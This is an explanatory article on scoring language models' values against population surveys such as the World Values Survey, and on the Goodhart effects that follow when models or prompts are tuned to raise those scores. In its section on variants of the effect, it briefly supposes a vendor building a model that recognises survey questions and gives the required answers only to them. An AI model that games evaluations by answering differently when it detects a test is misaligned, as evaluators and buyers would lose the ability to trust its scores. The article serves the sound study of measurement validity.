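# Goodhart effects of tuning language models to match value surveys

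## How surveys are used to score a language model's values

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer questions about religion, politics and family life. To find out whose views those answers resemble, researchers give a model multiple-choice questions that survey institutes have already asked thousands of people, then compare the two sets of answers. The resulting survey-matching score measures how close the model's answers are to those of a human population. Many researchers read a high score as evidence that the model is aligned with that population, in the limited sense that it gives the same opinions.

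The method took its present form in 2023. Since then, and especially in 2025 and 2026, researchers have deliberately tuned models to raise their scores. Optimising a measure can weaken its link to what it was meant to track. This is called a Goodhart effect, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. How much it threatens survey-matching scores depends on how those scores work.

### The surveys and the test sets

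The best-known instrument is the World Values Survey (WVS), a global research project on people's values and beliefs. Since 1981, its interviewers have put a standard questionnaire to representative national samples in almost 120 societies, over seven waves. A sister project, the European Values Study (EVS), asks many of the same questions. The questions that both projects have repeated over the years make up the Integrated Values Surveys, according to the WVS's *WVS/EVS trend 1981-2022*. The EVS counts 666,907 cases in them, from 466 surveys in 118 countries and territories.

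The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American institute, runs the Global Attitudes surveys across many countries and the American Trends Panel within the United States. NORC at the University of Chicago runs the General Social Survey, which is also American. A survey family is all the surveys that one institution runs with a shared design. Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module is a shorter questionnaire. Its answers are combined into country scores on dimensions such as individualism and power distance (the readiness to accept unequal power).

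Two datasets use such surveys to test language models. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which contains 1,498 questions from the American Trends Panel, with answers from the American public as a whole and from 60 demographic groups. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen et al., 2023) followed with GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the WVS, with answers by country.

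Both papers' results for particular models are now out of date. OpinionQA tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs that predate GPT-4, and GlobalOpinionQA was first tested on a single early model from Anthropic. The datasets are still in use, however. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) takes 500 items from each for a pool of 3,041, and adds 250 questions from polls whose fieldwork began in October or early November 2026, so that no earlier model could have been trained on the results. *Sample What You Say* (2026) uses GlobalOpinionQA to test whether a model's answers can vary as much as the distribution it states. Some findings have lasted too. In its review of the literature, *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) lists as recurring results that models' answers resemble those of the United States and other Western countries, and that naming another country moves the answers only part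 of the way towards that country's.

### Four steps to a score

A researcher first writes the prompt, usually by copying the survey's wording and labelling each option with a letter or number. Details that should be irrelevant can change the model's answer. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models and found a strong bias towards whichever option was labelled A. Reversing the two answers to a question about the respondent's sex could make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, appear to represent a population with far too many women instead of far too few. Researchers can correct for this bias by asking each question with the options in every possible order and averaging the results, but many later studies do not.

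Researchers then extract an answer from the model. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Santurkar and colleagues took the probabilities of the option letters, dropped the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to sum to one. Where a company hides those probabilities, researchers can ask the same question many times and count the replies. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, did this with 100 queries for each simulated type of person. Other researchers take a single reply or ask the model to state the percentages directly.

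The choice of method matters a good deal. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compared two of these methods on a US election survey. Stated percentages kept roughly the human spread of opinion, while replies from one simulated person at a time were much too alike. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a similar earlier finding by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto that a model can describe a group's opinions accurately and still fail to reproduce them when it answers repeatedly.

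Refusals also affect scoring at this step. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models. Under one of the prompts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave usable answers 79.0 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 96.7 percent. The two models had almost the same score, but on different sets of questions.

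The third step, which involves most of the mathematics, compares the model's answer with the human one. The fourth averages the result over questions, and often over countries or groups.

### Measures of closeness

Exact-match accuracy is the share of cases in which the model picks the same option as the human source. One version rewards agreement with individuals, as in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025), which compares the model's answers with those of 100 WVS respondents on 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. The other rewards agreement with a country's most common answer, as in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compares that answer with the model's most probable option.

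Accuracy ignores how the remaining answers fall. The Wasserstein distance takes them all into account: it is the least amount of probability, times the distance moved, that turns one answer distribution into the other. For ordered options numbered 1 to $N$, let $F_P(k)$ be the share of human answers at option $k$ or below, and $F_Q(k)$ the same share for the model. The normalised distance is then

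$$\hat W = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)\right|.$$

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are the same, and 1 when all the people choose one end of the scale and the model always chooses the other. OpinionQA reports one minus this distance, so a higher score means a closer match.

Santurkar and colleagues chose the measure because survey options have an order. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is less wrong than one that answers "not at all", but a measure that ignored the order would score them the same. In an example from Czolgowski and Iyasele, the normalised distance between a model's answers and those of the people it was meant to match was 0.365. Asked to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10, 37 percent of American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education chose 10, while Bielik-11B, a Polish model answering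 as such a man, chose 5 in 90 percent of its answers.

Jensen-Shannon similarity takes no account of order. It compares each distribution with their midpoint $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

This quantity is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance. Durmus and colleagues report one minus the distance, whereas Cao and colleagues report one minus the divergence, which in practice gives much higher numbers for the same answers. Some studies instead use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares and also ignores the order of the answer options.

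A different measure uses the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which political scientists drew to place countries on two axes, one running from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular-rational values. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) took the Integrated Values Surveys' answers to the ten questions behind the map, on matters such as trust, national pride and abortion, and applied principal component analysis, a method that replaces many correlated answers with a few summary scores. The first two scores, rescaled as $1.81\,PC_1+0.38$ and $1.61\,PC_2-0.01$, are the coordinates. A country's point is the average over its respondents, and a model's point comes from its own ten answers. The score is the straight-line distance between the two points. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was 0.20 units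 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

The map's two axes explain 39 percent of the variation in the human answers, so models with quite different answers can share a point, and the map doesn't show the spread of opinion within a country. The coordinates can also be unstable. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models and found that changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, though another moved by 0.11. On 49 of 117 model-question pairs, the noise from random sampling and prompt wording exceeded the spread between models. These results are a reason to distrust fine rankings of models, but they are less of a threat to the broad finding, since every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place fell in the self-expressive half of the map.

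### A worked example

Cao and colleagues report how respondents in Andorra answered the World Values Survey question "How interested would you say you are in politics?" 15.16 percent said they were very interested, 29.02 percent somewhat, 28.31 percent not very and 27.51 percent not at all.

Suppose a model knows nothing and gives each option 25 percent. The cumulative human shares are 15.16, 44.18 and 72.49 percent, against 25, 50 and 75 for the model. The gaps are 9.84, 5.82 and 2.51 points, which sum to 18.17; dividing by three gives a normalised Wasserstein distance of about 0.061. Now suppose that the model always gives the modal answer, "somewhat interested". Its cumulative shares are 0, 100 and 100, the gaps sum to 98.49 points, and the distance is about 0.328. The same arithmetic for the other measures, and for two further ways of answering, gives:

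| Way of answering | Exact match with individuals | Normalised Wasserstein distance (lower is better) | 1 − Jensen-Shannon divergence | 1 − Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 25.0% | 0.061 | 0.989 | 0.895 |
| Always "somewhat interested" (modal answer) | 29.0% | 0.328 | 0.496 | 0.290 |
| Always "not very interested" (median answer) | 28.3% | 0.290 | 0.488 | 0.285 |
| Random draws from Andorra's own distribution | 26.3% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

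The blind guess does very well on every measure of distribution because Andorrans happen to be evenly divided. The modal answer scores highest on exact match, beating even a perfect copy of the Andorran public, which agrees with a randomly chosen Andorran only 26.3 percent of the time. Tuning for exact match therefore tends to push a model towards one confident answer. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports this conflict in real models, where such changes can worsen the fit to the overall distribution.

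The third row is relevant to studies that take one reply per question. No single reply can do better on Wasserstein distance than the median answer, which still scores 0.290 here. Even a model with complete knowledge of Andorra could not beat that score if it answered only once.

### Baselines and the sampling floor

A uniform baseline is the score from guessing that every answer is equally likely, where lower is better. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) calculated a baseline of 0.178 on about 500 OpinionQA questions and 0.208 on 133 questions from the General Social Survey. They treat these figures as upper bounds, but untuned models can do worse. On the OpinionQA questions, Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, scored between 0.173 and 0.195 depending on how the prompt described the group. The much larger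 Llama-3-70B scored 0.138 with one description and 0.209 with another.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, once they averaged out the effects of option order, the models' answers were on average no closer to the US census than to a uniform distribution over the options. The models seemed to best represent the groups whose own answers were closest to uniform, so a model could appear to share a group's views only because both sets of answers were near uniform. The models they tested are now old, and instruction-tuned models above 70 billion parameters had already begun to give answers closer to the census data. But the same check takes almost no effort and can be applied to any model.

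A modal-answer baseline guards against the opposite error, in which a model reproduces each group's most common answer but not the variation within the group. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 came close to this in 2023, typically putting more than 99 percent of its probability on one option. For studies that score individual answers, it is also useful to compare the model with a simple statistical predictor that uses only demographics. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), every model scored 13.9 to 21.8 accuracy points below such a predictor on WVS questions when it had to give a single answer. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compares models with real answers shuffled at random among the respondents, which preserves the distribution of answers but removes most of the information about individuals.

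The human sampling floor limits how well a model can score. Survey respondents are a sample, and another thousand Andorrans would have given slightly different percentages, so even a model that knew the true national distribution would not score exactly zero. Its expected distance on the Andorran question is about 0.011 for a simple random sample of 1,000 people. For a subgroup of 40, it is about 0.055, which is hardly better than the blind guess.

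Researchers usually estimate the floor from the human data. Suh and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the original respondents and estimated a floor of 0.031 for OpinionQA and 0.033 for the General Social Survey. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) randomly splits each group of at least 40 respondents in half and measures the distance between the halves to check a formula that also covers smaller groups. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) also scores one sample of people against another. When the model's answers come from repeated queries, they have sampling error too, and *Sample What You Say* subtracts the error that a perfect sampler would make with the same number of draws.

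A score means little without a uniform baseline, a modal-answer baseline and the sampling floor to compare it with. A Wasserstein distance of 0.10 would be worse than a blind guess on the Andorran question. The same distance, averaged over Suh and colleagues' General Social Survey questions, would be about three-fifths of the way from a blind guess to the sampling floor.

### Default answers and group prediction

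The same distance can measure two different things, depending on whether the prompt names a country, group or persona. If it names none, the model gives its default answers, which researchers collected to learn whose values a model expresses without being told whose to express. Santurkar and colleagues found that each of their 60 demographic groups gave answers closer to those of the American public as a whole than any of their nine models did.

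In group prediction, the model answers as a named population would, or forecasts that population's answers. A good score shows knowledge about the group, which doesn't require sharing its values. For example, a model can predict Jordanians' answers on religion while its default answers stay close to those of Finns.

A model's knowledge of how a group would answer may also be crude. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 percent. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, it gave that option 73.9 percent, though only about 31 percent of Russians had chosen it. The model had picked up Russia's reputation for conservatism and applied it too broadly.

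In practice, the two kinds of answer can be hard to separate. Tao and colleagues obtained what they call default responses by telling the model that it was "an average human being", which is itself a weak persona. Wedgwood and colleagues separated the framings more carefully, using prompts that said the user came from a country, told the model to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict such a person's answer. GPT-5.4's average gap to the WVS distributions was 0.336, 0.313 and 0.270 respectively. None of these gaps could have come near zero, because each compared single replies with a distribution of answers. The gaps can still be compared with each other, and because they vary with the prompt, a claim of "cultural alignment" is incomplete unless it specifies the prompt.

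### How the score became a target

In 2023, a survey-matching score served as an outside check on a language model. Developers trained their models to predict text and then to be helpful and harmless, and they could not have trained them to match OpinionQA because it did not yet exist. If a model's default answers matched a population's, and the match beat the baselines, the model had most likely absorbed opinions like that population's. The results could also be unwelcome, as when Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's models represented the American public less well after training on human feedback, which was supposed to bring them closer to people.

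Durmus and colleagues warned that surveys designed for people have limited validity as measures of a model, and Tao and colleagues did not assume that survey answers predict how a model behaves in ordinary conversation. Santurkar and colleagues asked readers not to treat OpinionQA as a benchmark to be "indiscriminately optimized". Their own score for group prediction still involved a little optimisation, because for each question they tried three ways of describing the group and kept the one that produced the closest match to the human answers.

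Researchers now seek better scores in three ways. The first is prompting. The simplest method is to name a country in the prompt. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) applies DSPy, software that can search for better-scoring prompts, to the cultural-map procedure of Tao and colleagues. The second is training. Cao and colleagues trained models to reproduce WVS distributions, and Suh and colleagues did the same with Pew's. Czolgowski and Iyasele used the WVS to find the people whom a model matched worst, then trained it on those people's answers to other questions. The third is selection, in which a developer or buyer compares several models on a survey test such as WorldValuesBench, which is made from the WVS, and keeps the one with the best score. Selection doesn't change any of the models, but the winning score is no longer a neutral measurement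 because the model was chosen for it.

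## Why a score can stop tracking its purpose once it is a target

In the early 1970s, central banks in the United Kingdom and several other countries set targets for the money supply, hoping to control inflation. They tended to choose the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July, Charles Goodhart remarked that any regularity economists find in their statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

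In a later account, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart called the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The better-known wording is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes students less well the more it is expected.

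Taken literally, Strathern's sentence means that every target is a bad measure. How far it holds for a survey-matching score depends on why the score and alignment differ.

### The score as alignment plus error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from a simple equation:

$$M = G + \xi.$$

$M$ is the measure that someone optimises, here a survey-matching score on which higher is better. $G$ is the goal it stands for, here the model's alignment with the population. The error $\xi$ is the difference between them, and it includes whatever moves the score without moving alignment, such as a lucky choice of questions or familiarity with the questionnaire. Nobody can observe $G$ directly, so the equation can help us reason about a real score but can't correct it. The size of the error also depends on what the user wants. For a pollster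 who only needs forecasts of survey results, $G$ is close to $M$ by definition.

Suppose a developer has 100 candidates, which could be models or prompts, and keeps the one with the highest score. Let alignment $G$ and the error be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 3.55. Because $G$ and the error contribute equally to the variation in scores, they also contribute equally, on average, to the winning score. The winner's expected $G$ is therefore about 1.77, and its expected error is the same.

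The developer has still gained a good deal, because a candidate picked at random would have an expected $G$ of 0. A larger search would increase both the alignment and the amount by which the score overstates it. The best of 10 candidates has an expected score of 2.18 and an expected $G$ of 1.09, while the best of 1,000 has 4.58 and 2.29. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the general rule that the gain in score grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ for $N$ candidates, and that the genuine share of this gain stays fixed at the squared correlation between measure and goal, which is one half here.

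### When the error has a heavy tail

That reassuring result depends on the normal distribution, under which very large errors are extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied what happens under other distributions when a selector keeps a shrinking top fraction of candidates.

They found only a very weak Goodhart effect when errors were normally distributed. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between score and goal among the remaining candidates falls to zero, but very slowly. If the error's standard deviation is a quarter of the goal's, their approximation suggests that the score remains a useful guide until the selector keeps about one candidate in 3,000.

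A power-law error has a heavier tail, so very large values are much more common. With such an error and a goal that can only vary between 0 and 1, stricter selection first raises the expected goal and then lowers it, until the selected candidates are no better than ones picked at random. A poorly aligned candidate needs a larger error than a well-aligned one to pass a high threshold. Power-law errors that exceed a given value tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to that value, so the poorly aligned candidates that pass overshoot the threshold by more and get the highest scores.

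A good correlation between a measure and its goal before optimisation does little to prevent the two from diverging afterwards. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimated how addictive its content was. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Of 100,000 settings, the one that scored best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best score on the goal was 56,539.

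Survey-matching scores usually run from 0 to 1, so their errors are bounded. Choosing the top scorer from a pool of models can still fail as it would with unbounded errors. If 99 models have small errors and the developer of one other model trained it on the test answers, that other model will score highest whatever its alignment. Choosing by score is then no better than choosing at random.

These results assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is doubtful for survey tuning, since the same training can change both. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. Let $a$ be the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ the covariance between them. If both are normal, then for a high threshold $m$

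$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M>m]\approx\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

With $a=b=1$ and $c=0$, the fraction is one half, as in the 100-candidate example. Majka and El-Mhamdi require the goal to vary more than the error, which makes the fraction positive. Alignment keeps rising with the score even though the correlation among the top candidates fades, a combination they call benign.

Without that condition, the fraction can be negative. If $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, it is $-0.25$, so alignment falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score, even without a heavy tail. Tuning could produce this pattern if the changes that raised the score most also damaged alignment most. Majka and El-Mhamdi also give a heavy-tailed example in which large errors occur alongside low values of the goal, and optimisation drives the goal towards its minimum.

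### Four ways the link can weaken

The equation doesn't show where the error comes from. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. The survey cases below illustrate these mechanisms but are not findings.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect in the example of the 100 candidates, where selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to drafting basketball players on height alone. In survey tuning, a company might compare many models on 50 World Values Survey questions and keep the one with the highest score. Part of that model's lead would come from luck in which questions the test included.

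In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Suppose that, among untuned models, those with closer survey matches also give advice that people in the country find more acceptable. If a researcher then trains a model until its score nears the sampling floor, that model will be unlike any of the models originally observed. The relationship might still hold at such scores, but there is no evidence that it does. *Embedded Agency* notes that this kind of failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change can be sharp.

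Causal Goodhart arises when someone intervenes to raise a measure and the intervention changes the measure's relationship with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills, which is likely to make scores on two different tests correlate less than before. Similarly, training a model on the layout of multiple-choice questionnaires could raise its scores on every survey without changing the opinions it expresses in conversation.

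The adversarial variant requires a second party with different aims. If a government bought only models that matched its citizens' survey answers, a vendor could build one that recognised survey questions and gave the required answers only to those.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects to including the regressional variant in the list because it doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and any definition broad enough to include it is very broad. The objection has some force, since Goodhart described relationships that broke down, whereas in the example of the 100 candidates the score is still a usable guide, even though it overstates the winner's quality.

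### What a higher score may reflect

When tuning raises a survey-matching score, at least four different changes could be responsible.

The model may have memorised the items. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four psychological questionnaires, including one on personal values. The models supplied the missing key word of an item 39 percent of the time on average, and OpenAI's GPT-5 79 percent of the time. When told to aim for a particular score, GPT-5 missed by only 0.10 points on average, against 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale. The missing-word test is better evidence of memorisation, because a capable model could work out how to reach a target score without having seen the questionnaire. None of the four questionnaires is a population survey, but the World Values Survey questions are just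 as easy to find online. If memorisation explains a gain in score, the gain should disappear on questions the model cannot have seen.

Tuning may also teach a model the answer format and the typical shapes of survey answers, for example that few people choose the most extreme option on certain kinds of question. This learning carries over to new questions, so testing on them can't reveal it. Cao and colleagues ran a control that can, in which they randomly swapped the country named in the prompt. On questions kept out of training, their method cut the Wasserstein distance of Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, from 0.130 to 0.073. The tuned model still scored 0.077 with the wrong countries in the prompts, so over nine-tenths of the improvement did not depend on naming the right country.

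A third possibility is that the model has become better at predicting a group's answers, in which case the gain should shrink when the prompt names the wrong country. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports such a drop on the European Social Survey, although the model ranked countries roughly correctly without reproducing the distances between them. A model can also respond to a country's name without knowing the country accurately. In *Signal or Spurious Cue?* (2026), models kept following a country label even when the prompt said the label was random.

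Finally, the model's conduct may have changed, so that it gives different advice or makes different choices when nobody mentions a survey or a country. Only tests outside the questionnaire can establish this. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) has a suitable design because it trains on survey ratings and its tests include both survey questions kept out of tuning and behavioural benchmarks. A model that can identify which action fits a value may still not choose that action. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that models were up to 6.6 percent worse at choosing actions that fit a value when playing someone who held it than when simply identifying the fitting action.

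The table gives the pattern to expect if only one of these changes has taken place. Real tuning will often produce a mixture.

| Source of the gain | New survey questions | Wrong country in the prompt | Behaviour outside surveys, with no country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised items | Gain disappears | Gain shrinks if the model memorised answers by country | No change |
| Answer format and typical shapes | Gain remains | Gain remains | No change |
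| Better group prediction | Gain remains | Gain shrinks or disappears | No change |
| Changed conduct | Gain remains | Uninformative: default answers have moved too | Moves towards the population's values |

### Overfitting and the questionnaire-alignment gap

The first column of the table shows why researchers often test tuned models on held-out questions, and why those tests are not enough. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) distinguishes two ways training can fail to achieve its aim: estimation error, which arises because developers train on a finite sample of cases, and misspecification, which arises because the objective differs from what the developer wants. More data from the same source will not fix misspecification.

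In survey tuning, estimation error takes the form of overfitting: the model does well on particular questions and worse on others that the same institute might have asked. Misspecification is the questionnaire-alignment gap, the difference between giving a population's answers to survey questions and being aligned with that population. Splitting the error accordingly gives

$$M = G + u + v,$$

where $u$ belongs to the particular questions and $v$ is common to all questionnaires of the same kind.

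If the error's variance in the 100-candidate example is divided equally between $u$ and $v$, the winner still scores 3.55, made up of 1.77 for alignment and about 0.89 for each kind of error. On a fresh set of questions, the old $u$ disappears and the new one averages zero, so the expected score falls to 2.66, which still overstates alignment by half. If all the error were $v$, which is common to both sets of questions, the expected score would not drop, and the fresh questions would seem to confirm the 3.55. Statistical methods for reusing a test set safely have the same limit, since they deal only with $u$.

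Better questions may not close the gap between self-report and behaviour either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) built a 100-item questionnaire around traits on which language models differ from one another, instead of human personality traits. The models' descriptions of themselves still did not track their behaviour, except on verbosity. The questionnaire concerns personality, so the result may not fully apply to opinions on religion or politics. But it is evidence against the idea that the gap arises only because the questions were written for people.

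### A working test, and the case for optimising

Since nobody can observe $G$, a practical test needs a measurable substitute. From here on, a result counts as a Goodhart effect if the target score rises while a second measure, which nobody optimised, stays flat or falls. The second measure must be relevant to what people use the score for, and the change in the target must be larger than sampling noise. This test is deliberately stricter than Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional variant. In the example of the 100 candidates, an independent second measure of alignment would rise with the first, but by less, so the result would not count. A flat result can mislead if the second measure is too crude to detect a real improvement.

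Tuning can pass this test, and often should. Optimising a good proxy usually improves the goal at first, and may continue to do so indefinitely if the errors are normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also prove that if the error's tail is sufficiently thinner than the goal's, the measure becomes an excellent guide under strong selection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a proxy needs to be validated under the selection pressure that people will apply to it, but accepts that not every proxy becomes harmful. Cao and colleagues' tuned models improved on questions, countries and a Pew survey that they had not been trained on, so simple memorisation of the training items cannot be the whole explanation.

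Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that under strong optimisation the harmful case is plausibly the default and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. Their argument concerns general-purpose AI systems under heavy and continuing optimisation, and a short round of survey fine-tuning applies far less pressure. Even so, developers tuning on surveys can't locate the turning point in advance either. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites work by Gao and colleagues that measured how far true reward diverges from proxy reward as optimisation grows, but no comparable curve exists for surveys in general. A developer has to keep checking a second measure during tuning, because an earlier correlation won't show when to stop.

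Whether tuning appears to produce a Goodhart effect can depend on which second measure is used to check for it. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) trained Tulu 3 70B, an open model based on Meta's Llama 3.1, on 15 World Values Survey questions from twelve countries, then tested it on six others. The model's accuracy in predicting individual answers rose from 49.7 to 57.9 percent. Its dispersion retention, the standard deviation of its simulated answers divided by that of the human answers, fell from 0.64 to 0.50, where 1 would mean that it kept the full human spread. That drop indicates a Goodhart effect, but the Wasserstein distance to the human distributions, which Ziaei did not normalise, improved from 0.69 to 0.55. The model's answers moved closer to each country's answers overall but lost more of the disagreement within the country. The tuning therefore helped with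 estimating roughly what a population thinks, though the original model would have been better for studying how divided that population is.

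## Prompts that move a model toward a country's survey answers

The easiest way to raise a survey-matching score is cultural prompting, telling the model to answer as someone from a named country. It requires no training or access to the model's internals. Tao and colleagues tested it on five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024, for 107 countries and territories.

### A sentence about birth and residence

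The researchers asked each model the ten cultural-map questions, first with a default prompt and then with a country added, as in "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand". To reduce the effect of wording, they repeated both versions with synonyms such as "typical person" and averaged the results. They tested GPT-3 with only the first wording because OpenAI withdrew it before they could test the others.

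When the prompt named a country, GPT-4o's average distance from the countries' real positions on the map fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the model moved closer to 71.0 percent of them. For the other four models, the share was between 72.6 and 81.3 percent, but this share is a poor measure of how much a model improved. GPT-3 moved closer to 80.4 percent of countries, yet its average distance fell only from 2.39 to 2.11.

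Some countries also had errors much larger than the average. For Jordan, the prompt cut GPT-4o's distance from 4.10 to 0.36. For Finland, where the default answers had been almost exactly right, the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43, so the prompt must have moved the model's answers by at least 2.23 units. The results for Switzerland, Luxembourg and Andorra were about as bad. Taiwan's distance rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

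### Letting software write the prompt

Tao and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand and did not adjust them to improve the score. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, by Maksim Eren and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, turns the same distance into an explicit target. They worked with five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, Google's Gemma 3, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Their hand-written prompt was "You are a citizen of X." They compared it with prompts that the DSPy software found by searching, roughly as follows:

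1. A second language model, the proposer, writes several candidate instructions for answering as someone from a given country.
2. The model under study answers the ten questions under each instruction, once for every country in a training set.
3. The software converts each set of ten answers into a point on the cultural map.
4. It measures the distance from that point to the country's real position, and averages the distances over the training countries.
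5. It keeps the instruction with the lowest average, and the search continues from there.

If $\mu_c(\theta)$ is the model's point for country $c$ under instruction $\theta$, and $\nu_c$ is the point for the country's human respondents, the search looks for

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\lVert \mu_c(\theta)-\nu_c\rVert,$$

where $C$ is the set of training countries. The right-hand side is the average of Tao and colleagues' distance, so the measure that had served to evaluate prompts now also selects them.

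Eren and colleagues tried two search methods. COPRO repeatedly rewrites one instruction, much as in the list above. MIPROv2 searches more widely. It can add worked examples to the prompt, and it uses the scores of earlier attempts to decide which combination to try next. They ran each method with a small proposer (Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters) and a large one (GPT-OSS, 120 billion).

The results depended heavily on the model. The best optimised prompt cut Llama 4's mean distance by 59 percent, from 2.006 with the hand-written prompt to 0.818. Llama 3.3's mean distance was lower with the hand-written prompt (0.973) than with the best optimised one (1.021). For Gemma 3 and the GPT-OSS models, only MIPROv2 with the large proposer consistently beat the hand-written prompt.

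Much of Llama 4's gain from the search may have come from fixing a prompt that happened to suit that model badly. The same plain sentence left Llama 4 two units away but put Llama 3.3 within one, and after optimisation the two models were fairly close together.

### What holding out countries can show

A search over many prompts will find some that do well by luck, so Eren and colleagues tested their prompts on countries left out of the search. They divided the countries into five groups, searched on four, measured the distance on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. An optimised prompt can do worse than a plain sentence on the test group because the prompt that does best on one set of countries may not do best on another.

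The design rules out one kind of overfitting. If the instruction had only stored corrections for particular countries, such as a note that Jordanians are devout, it would not have helped with countries outside the training set. The test would be stricter if each group were a whole cultural region, because otherwise a prompt tuned on Sweden and Norway may be tested on Denmark, which is culturally similar.

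But the ten questions and the metric stayed the same, so holding out countries doesn't remove error specific to those questions or error common to all questionnaires. For example, an instruction to avoid extreme answers might bring the model's answers to these ten questions closer to nearly every country's average while making its answers to other questions worse.

Errors can also cancel out on the map. National pride and the importance of God both move a country towards the traditional end of the same axis, so a model that overstates a country's pride and understates its faith can match the country's position with two wrong answers. A human researcher writing one prompt is unlikely to hit on such combinations, but a search that minimizes only the distance does nothing to avoid them. It is unknown whether DSPy found any, and they could not be detected from a fall in the distance.

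The working test for a Goodhart effect requires a second measure that wasn't optimised. The held-out countries were scored with the same ten questions, so Llama 4's improvement neither demonstrates a Goodhart effect nor counts against one. Eren and colleagues call the ten questions a proxy and write that a smaller distance "does not necessarily imply culturally appropriate behavior in open-ended generation". They suggest testing the prompts on tasks such as summarising policy documents.

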